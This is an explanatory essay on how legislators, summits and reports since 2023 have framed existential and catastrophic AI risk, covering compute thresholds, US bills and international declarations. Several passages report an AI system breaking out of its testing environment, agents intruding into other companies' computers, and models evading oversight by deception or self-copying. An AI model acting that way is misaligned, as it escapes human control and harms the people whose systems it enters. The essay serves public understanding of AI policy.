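# Regulating AI to prevent catastrophic damage: how governments have framed existential and catastrophic risk since 2023

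## Basic terms and a timeline, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have passed laws, issued orders and signed declarations that treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible cause of mass death, enormous economic loss or the loss of human control over machines. Most of these texts concern a small group of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the few companies that can afford to build them. Officials agree much less about what they are trying to prevent. Some speak of human extinction, others of weapons, and a few legislatures have written a specific number of deaths into law.

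How officials frame an AI risk tends to determine who regulates it and how. In April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a restricted set of users. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Officials who see such a model as a weapon are likely to use export controls, and on June 12 the federal government did, blocking access for people who are not US citizens. Officials who see it as a consumer product that may be unsafe are likely to think of the agency that approves medicines. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, made that comparison in May, while the White House was considering a rule requiring developers to get government clearance before release, as the National Law Review reported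 in *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

Anyone who sees the beginnings of a threat to humanity will find both answers too limited. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human intelligence, and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists the ability to access secured computer systems without authorization among the criteria in their bill's definition of superintelligence. That ability is close to what alarmed Washington about Mythos.

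Framing is the choice of which harms a policy text names and how it describes them, which affects which remedies look natural. A framing can be true and sincere, and Mythos could find the same vulnerabilities whichever agency took up the matter. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for legislation that would protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A legislator who started from that list would have little reason to propose an audit for biological weapons.

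### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Because that definition is too vague for a statute, legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading federal bill, uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for its heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25, and lets officials designate a model below it if they think the model is dangerous enough.

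Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations. People use the abbreviation FLOPs for both this total and the number of operations per second. A data center with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would do 10^19 a second and take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

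One can also estimate the total from the model itself. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. For a model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25,

which would put it over the European line and under the Californian one.

Training computation is harder to add up for real models because training now has several stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) separates pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of raw text, from the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. SB 53 counts both, along with any later fine-tuning or other material modification. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the total, according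 to the research group Epoch AI, and more pretraining fairly reliably meant a stronger model. Developers have since come to rely on other methods, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and AI-generated training data. These can use a lot of computation that the rules often don't count.

A model can be at the frontier in the ordinary sense and still fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's definition of a "frontier model". CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On December 4, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported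 the statement in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models.

Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. A lower threshold covers many more models, and the number grows every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. One advantage of compute over capability tests is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to take this into account when it recommends changes to the definitions, which it must first do by January 1, 2027.

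### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The opening findings of SB 53 distinguish between catastrophic risks from "malicious uses" and those from "malfunctions", and list loss of control as an example alongside hacking and biological attacks.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as getting a model to help make a nerve agent. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, a model that helps run a power grid might misread a sensor and cut off a city's power until the operators notice, switch the model off and restore the supply. Loss of control means that a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and they cannot readily correct or stop it. The difficulty of correcting or stopping the system separates loss of control from an ordinary accident. That difficulty varies, since a system might resist correction for an hour or be impossible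 to ever shut down.

The right precautions depend on the cause of the harm. To prevent misuse, a developer can screen customers, refuse certain requests and guard the model's weights from theft. These measures help little if the model itself is the source of the harm. In that case, the natural precautions are testing before release, monitoring, and a working means of shutdown, which Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require.

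Real events do not always fit these categories neatly. In July 2026, according to a statement from Lori Trahan's office, an advanced AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and reached systems it was never supposed to access. To the victim, this looks like a cyberattack, the standard example of misuse, but no human attacker had ordered it.

### Four phases

Governments and AI companies voiced alarm in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Heads of government spoke publicly about the risk of human extinction, OpenAI called for powerful models to be licensed, and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the compute threshold that most American state bills still use as their reference point.

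In May 2024, leading companies agreed in Seoul to publish frontier AI frameworks, documents on how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The EU enacted the first big law, the AI Act, in June. The first big defeat for regulation came in September, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that CSIS said went much further than the European law.

In 2025 the US government shifted its focus to competition with China and a narrower sense of security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The word "safety" disappeared from the title of the Paris summit and from the names of the British and American safety institutes. US states still passed AI laws, with California enacting SB 53 in September and New York enacting its RAISE Act in December. That same month, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department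 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

Talk of catastrophic risk returned in 2026, more because of what models could do than because of argument. Mythos led the White House to consider compulsory vetting, but Trump's June order only set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. After the July break-out, discussion in Washington shifted from what models might help people do to what they might do unsupervised. In September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal and outside audits.

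### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on catastrophic risk from AI, but it does have state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. New York and Illinois have approved similar laws, and the Illinois law also requires outside evaluation. In Europe, the AI Act applies, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet its requirements. CSIS judges that the European regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

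The federal government has tried to override state AI laws without a statute of its own to replace them. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The attempts since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

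Congress has no shortage of bills. Four that Crowell & Moring describe give a fair idea of how far apart the starting points are.

| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Main remedy | Who would act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | AI that outstrips human control | Ban on release; pause on advanced development | A new federal agency |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Catastrophic risk above a set number of deaths or dollars | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Department of Commerce |
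| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents | A standing ability to shut systems down | Department of Homeland Security |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Hacking by AI agents | Liability of operators and developers | The courts |

The FRONTIER Act has perhaps the best-developed text, though its proposed terms have changed twice since June. A discussion draft that month would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The narrower bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23 would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would keep stricter state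 laws and override only weaker ones. The rewrite's full text is not yet out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) compiled their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes broad federal preemption of state AI laws, but he would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under this approach, whether a harm counts as catastrophic determines which level of government handles it.

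The Senate has achieved less than the House. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, the wider talks between the parties had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

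The November midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities fall short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto and the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate on most bills. Any federal law will therefore need Republican votes and probably the signature of Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

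Members of the lame-duck Congress are trying to use the annual defense bill to limit chip sales to China. On December 3 Trump signed a permitting law that requires new data centers to plan for the cost of their electricity, as Neenan (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*. Neither measure sets safety rules for models. Sanders said the same week that AI development should count as a national emergency, but lawmakers have not settled on the core ideas of a safety bill, or on preemption, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

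Six notions of the danger appear in these laws and bills and in the declarations that preceded them: existential risk, catastrophic harm, national security risk, catastrophic risk with a numerical threshold, systemic risk, and loss of control. They overlap, so a single incident can fall under several of them, or under none if the definitions are narrow enough. A government can define a danger precisely and still be wrong to base its rules on it.

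## Existential risk in official speech

Existential risk is the gravest of the six notions and the one that legislators use least. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard academic meaning, a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined it more briefly as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

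Both definitions cover more than extinction. Ord counts a world locked forever under a totalitarian regime, and Bostrom counts a "badly programmed" superintelligence that leaves people alive but with drastically poorer prospects. The damage must be permanent, so a plague that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organization RAND, that people may not know beforehand whether a collapse would be permanent.

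Congress defined existential risk more narrowly in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The academic and statutory definitions differ in cases that matter for AI.

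| Outcome | Bostrom and Ord | The 2022 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineered disease kills most people, and the survivors rebuild | Global catastrophe | Global catastrophe |
| An AI-run dictatorship rules the world forever, and nobody dies | Existential | Global catastrophe |
| Humans die out, and a thriving machine civilization replaces them | Existential for Ord, debatable for Bostrom | Existential |
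| A few thousand people survive and never recover | Existential | Depends on what counts as extinction |

The third case is debatable because Bostrom's wording protects intelligent life from Earth, which might include machines. The fourth depends on the definition of extinction, since some researchers treat humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. The second case is the biggest problem for the statute because an AI takeover need not kill anyone. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky quipped in 1970 that computers in control "might decide to keep us as pets". Under the act, that would not be an existential catastrophe.

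The drafters also softened the text as it moved through Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* referred to events that could "destroy" civilization and threats that could "lead to human extinction", but Congress dropped both phrases. The law defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" as those that could cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to civilization. Read literally, that definition covers a long national blackout, even though a blackout would not threaten human extinction.

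### What Congress asked for and what RAND answered

The act imposes duties on the government but none on AI developers. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to report to Congress within a year, and must do so every ten years after that. Each report must give expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It must do the same for individual threats where this is "reasonably feasible and credible". The Secretary must also plan how to supply food, water, shelter and other basic needs after a catastrophe, and a national exercise must test the plan. The act's examples of threats end with "emerging technologies" and do not name AI.

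RAND carried out the assessment for the department. It could give the numbers Congress wanted for some hazards: an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole planet strikes roughly every 10 million years, and a volcanic supereruption happens about every 15,000 years. It gave no numbers of its own for AI. Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

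The assessment treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. A leader might retaliate against a missile attack that a faulty AI warning system had falsely reported. A model built to discover drugs can propose toxic molecules if its operators reward toxicity, though someone still has to make them in a laboratory. The assessment found "no compelling evidence" that humans could lose power to AI within 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises.

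The evidence for that 30-year judgment is thin. The same chapter reports that there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling on AI risk, so a lack of compelling evidence would be expected whether the danger was large or small. The two works cited for the judgment are about AI consciousness and whether models gain abilities suddenly, not takeover. The finding of deep uncertainty is better supported. Because of that uncertainty, nobody could say what society would be recovering from, so Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI. That left little for the act's food and shelter plans to address in the case of AI.

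### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

Most discussions of existential risk from AI describe a single abrupt event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis. In Bostrom's thought experiment, for example, a superintelligence told to make paperclips removes the humans who might switch it off and uses up the planet's resources. It does this because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, not out of malice.

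Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI could cause an existential catastrophe without superintelligence. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and concentrated wealth weaken institutions and public trust. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people are hard to organize because they no longer believe official information. Governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization collapses permanently.

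Ord excludes the slower route by defining a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", but this definition does not make that route less likely. A better objection, which Kasirzadeh considers, is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. The reply is that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be.

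The distinction matters to governments because the remedies differ. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI development modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends that many sector regulators watch their own fields and share data, much as financial regulators look for problems building up across banks. Disinformation is part of the existential risk on the accumulative view, but an official thinking only of the paperclip story could reasonably leave it to someone else.

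### How the phrase reached officials in 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed an agency to license powerful models, along with safety standards and independent audits. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old statement of Altman's about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

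That reading was much harder to sustain after May 30, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act three years later, also signed. The statement gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy. David Krueger, who had the idea, wanted it to be short enough that people who disagreed about such details could still sign. Politicians could also quote it without taking a position on them.

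The Senate subcommittee heard more specific warnings on July 25. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and asked for a testing and auditing regime. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. That proposal has looked less theoretical since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

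A week before that hearing, the United Nations Security Council held its first debate on AI. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the likes of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and announced an advisory board that would report by the end of the year. He also wanted a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Most of the speech dealt with more familiar matters, such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and surveillance.

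Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement's appeal to "mitigate the risk of extinction from AI" in her annual address in September. ANSA (2023) reported her proposal for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, again along the lines of the IPCC. Such a panel would study the danger and advise governments, but it could not stop a company from releasing a model.

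The fullest treatment by a head of government came from Britain on October 26, when Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the May statement and raised the possibility that humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He said this would happen only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over it yet. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious and the companies building the technology were themselves giving the warning.

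His proposals were modest by comparison. Britain would "not rush to regulate", he argued, because a government could hardly write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. Instead it would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, hold a summit the following week and propose an expert panel. There is a decent case for testing first, because a regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's word. But a government could use the same reasoning to postpone legislation for as long as the technology keeps changing. The declaration that governments signed at the summit, held at Bletchley Park, mentioned catastrophic harm but not extinction.

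In Washington, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a closed forum on December 6 whose official title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The guests disagreed about how serious the danger was. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wanted strong controls on AI development, while the computer scientist Andrew Ng thought fears of extinction were badly overblown. The next May, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left any safety rules to Senate committees.

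These officials mostly meant a sudden catastrophe. Sunak tied the loss of control to superintelligence, and put bias and misinformation at the mild end of a scale that ran up to "the most extreme risks of all". Guterres described disinformation and polarization at length, but presented existential risk as a larger threat that still lay ahead. Neither suggested that the smaller harms might add up to the largest one. Some researchers supported this accumulative view. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the assessment for Homeland Security, told a RAND event that AI "might be a slow-moving catastrophe", like climate change.

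The officials were also repeating a claim made by others. Guterres attributed it to AI's creators, and von der Leyen and Sunak attributed it to the signatories of the May statement. None of them offered a government estimate of how likely extinction was, which was honest because no government had a reliable one. Their warnings were therefore only as credible as the people who had first made the claim, many of whom were running AI companies.

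### The House of Lords' doubts

In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on February 2, 2024, a House of Lords committee attached likelihoods and dates to the risks, which the speeches had not done. The committee judged it almost certain that no existential risk would materialize within three years and highly likely that none would within ten. It considered a lesser disaster, with thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage, unlikely within three years but did not rule it out.

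According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee thought the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and should turn toward economic opportunities and nearer dangers. Silicon UK reported that the committee considered some "apocalyptic" warnings exaggerated. But when the Lords debated the report that November, one peer said he was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development without meaningful regulation, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

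The forecasts have held so far. Humanity has not gone extinct, and no AI disaster has killed thousands of people in Britain. The three-year period ends in early 2027. This is weak evidence that the committee judged the risk correctly. If the true chance of an existential catastrophe had been 2% a year, which almost anyone would call alarming, the chance of avoiding one for three years would still have been 0.98³, or about 94%. The ten-year forecast cannot be checked until 2034.

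Other parts of the report have aged less well. The House of Lords committee hoped that worry about existential risk would fade as people understood the technology better, but it grew. The committee also noted that there were no agreed warning signs of capabilities escalating out of control. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, governments still had no agreed way to tell whether the incident was such a sign. Part of the problem is that the inquiry set out to examine the next three years, a period that suits budget planning but not a danger whose main feature is that it would be irreversible.

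Experts are now much more pessimistic than the committee about lesser catastrophes. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the period from 2025 to 2030. On average, the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results if organizations and governments took no further action, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions.

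These figures are consistent with what the Lords said about extinction, because the survey's definition of catastrophe included lesser harms. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. An expensive enough cyberattack would qualify even if it killed no one. The disagreement with the Lords is over harms worse than an ordinary disaster but short of human extinction.

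### September 2026

Talk of extinction returned to the center of American politics in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. One reason he gave was that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* has "in a decade", which would move the date from 2030 to 2036. In the Reuters version, Coxon was reporting what colleagues believed, so his statement is evidence about their beliefs more than about AI.

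On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with it. AI-related stocks fell around the world when markets opened on Monday, September 14. That day, President Trump replied by calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

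Trump's question weakens his conclusion. People who ask for rules that would ruin them are usually sincere, since they gain nothing by lying. A critic who suspects a hoax could more plausibly argue that the rules would help these companies by shutting out smaller rivals. Neither argument settles whether the danger is real, since the companies could be right or wrong about it whatever their motives.

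The president's position was that existing powers were enough, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules. In the same week as the public talk of human extinction, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", a standard that courts already apply to negligent drivers. Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

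### Why statutes avoid the term

The phrase "existential risk" is useful to politicians in speeches because it conveys the scale of the danger in two words without committing them to anything in particular. It is poorly suited to statutes, which have to specify what companies must do and when officials should step in.

The term "existential risk" gives a law no measurable trigger. Nobody can enforce a rule that applies only once humanity is extinct, and a rule that applies when extinction becomes likely needs a way to tell when that is. Willis and colleagues asked what actions a highly capable AI would have to take to count as a global catastrophic risk, and found no clear answer. One attempt to supply an answer, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), breaks broad dangers into step-by-step causal pathways, so that a developer or regulator could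 assess and block individual steps. A law based on such work would name those steps and would probably not need the word "existential".

An existential catastrophe caused by AI has no precedent. Regulators usually set standards from experience, by counting crashes, poisonings or reactor faults. Even asteroid impacts have left a geological record. The lack of precedent makes regulation harder but not impossible. Governments can license nuclear material without data from a nuclear war because they know which materials a bomb requires. For AI, the nearest equivalent is computing power, which is easier to measure than danger but, as recent models have shown, is an imperfect measure of it.

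Compensation also fails as a deterrent to catastrophic harm. Much of the law on dangerous products gives companies a reason to be careful by making whoever causes harm pay for it afterward, but after extinction no one would be left to sue or pay. The incentive also weakens for smaller catastrophes, since a developer worth $500 billion that caused $50 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1% of it. For harms this large, a legislature that wants to influence companies has to act before the harm occurs, through testing, licensing or prohibition.

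The 2022 act could define existential risk because it asked only for reports, plans and an exercise, none of which requires a legal trigger or a defendant. Even so, its plans for food, water and shelter assume there would be survivors. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence is the boldest attempt to legislate against the danger itself. It would prohibit a kind of machine, so no official would have to show that a particular model might end humanity.

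## Catastrophic harm in agreements between governments

Diplomats have avoided the phrase "existential risk" almost as carefully as legislators have. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, they used the term "catastrophic harm" instead, without defining it. In the key sentence of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union accepted that sentence.

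### The Bletchley paragraph

The sentence belongs to a paragraph on frontier AI, which the participants defined mainly as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". The definition needs no compute threshold, but "today" is ambiguous. The definition now covers a great many ordinary commercial models if the word means November 2023, but only a handful if it means whenever the definition is applied.

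The paragraph identifies two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what people meant it to pursue. For example, a model told to raise its test score is misaligned if it does so by stealing the answers. "Issues of control" is mild wording that could describe a chatbot ignoring an instruction or a system that nobody can shut down. Legislators who later wrote loss of control into law had to be more precise.

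The participants were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which they thought frontier AI might amplify. The declaration does not mention weapons or armed forces. An arms control expert would probably have written "biological weapons" instead of "biotechnology". Governments could sign the milder wording without opening their own military programs to discussion.

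The declaration doesn't mention extinction, and it sets no number of deaths or dollars at which a harm becomes catastrophic. It also creates no duty for companies. Governments "encourage" them to be transparent and "affirm" that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The governments themselves promise to cooperate, support research and build policies suited to their circumstances, but they qualify these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. If a developer had trained a model in 2024 that could copy itself onto other companies' computers, and had told nobody, it would be hard to identify any promise from Bletchley that the developer or its government had broken.

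These omissions largely explain why everyone could sign. Each participant could also find something it wanted in the text. The EU was then negotiating the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk, and the declaration allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk". Governments that feared overregulation got a reference to a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and developing countries got passages on the digital divide. China, which prefers the United Nations to smaller clubs, got a commitment to work through existing international forums. It could also accept the language about control without changing its position, because its own Global AI Governance Initiative, published two weeks earlier, had called for AI to remain under human control.

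Fortune (2023) described the declaration as mostly a good snapshot of what the signatories understood about AI at the time. That is fair, but the declaration still had some value. Leaders such as Rishi Sunak had already spoken about losing control of AI, but here the American and Chinese governments jointly acknowledged that AI might cause a catastrophe nobody intended.

### Severe risks at Seoul

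Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" but described the danger much more precisely. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They recognized the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. Researchers can test for most of these behaviors, which they could not do for "issues of control".

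The list of severe risks covers a terrorist group that uses a model to make a pathogen but not a government that does so, because the ministers left the conduct of states to the existing weapons conventions. It also omits cyberattacks, which had been a leading concern at Bletchley, yet two years after the list appeared, Mythos alarmed Washington because of its hacking ability.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a risk would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. The British hosts presented the plan as a concrete result in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but governments adopted no shared thresholds in Paris.

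China did not join the ministerial statement, but the Chinese company Zhipu was one of 16 AI companies that made a separate set of promises at Seoul. According to a UK government press release, each company would publish a safety framework stating when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". In the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level.

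No government at these summits promised anything as strong as the companies' promise to stop. The weakness of the companies' promise is that each company sets its own limit, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether it has crossed that limit. A company could comply by setting the limit so high that no plausible model would reach it.

### Paris and Delhi

The next summit statement left out almost all mention of catastrophe. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a text on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). China, France and India were among them. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that the signatories agreed to address risks to the "integrity of information" and referred to human rights, linguistic diversity and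 gender equality. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* found nothing concrete in the statement about AI safety. The statement did not even mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

The Paris AI summit also gave catastrophic risk little attention. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, organizations used hotels around the city to present their work on security threats because the main program had no room for it. An opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Present-day harms got little attention too, so the organizers had not dropped catastrophic risk to make room for them.

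The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain thought the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The American vice president, JD Vance, objected to regulation and told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said. He warned about excessive rules, which he thought could kill a transformative industry, ideological bias in AI systems, and authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and military power.

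The United States did endorse the declaration from the next summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, along with China, Britain and more than 80 other governments and organizations. India had organized the meeting around the "impact" of AI, and most of the declaration concerned access to computing power, skills and economic growth. On risk, the signatories supported secure and trustworthy AI and recognized the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, which the declaration did not establish.

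| Text | Harms named | Typical verbs | Obligations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm; cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation; issues of control | Affirm, resolve, encourage | Continued cooperation |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "Severe" risks; chemical and biological weapons; evading oversight | Recognize, acknowledge, plan | An "ambition" to propose thresholds |
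| Seoul companies, 2024 | Severe risks, with limits that each company sets | Commit, publish | A published framework; no development if risks are intolerable |
| Paris, 2025 | Threats to reliable information | Address, strengthen | None |
| Delhi, 2026 | Security and trust in general terms | Recognize, take note | None; voluntary initiatives |

### China's own vocabulary

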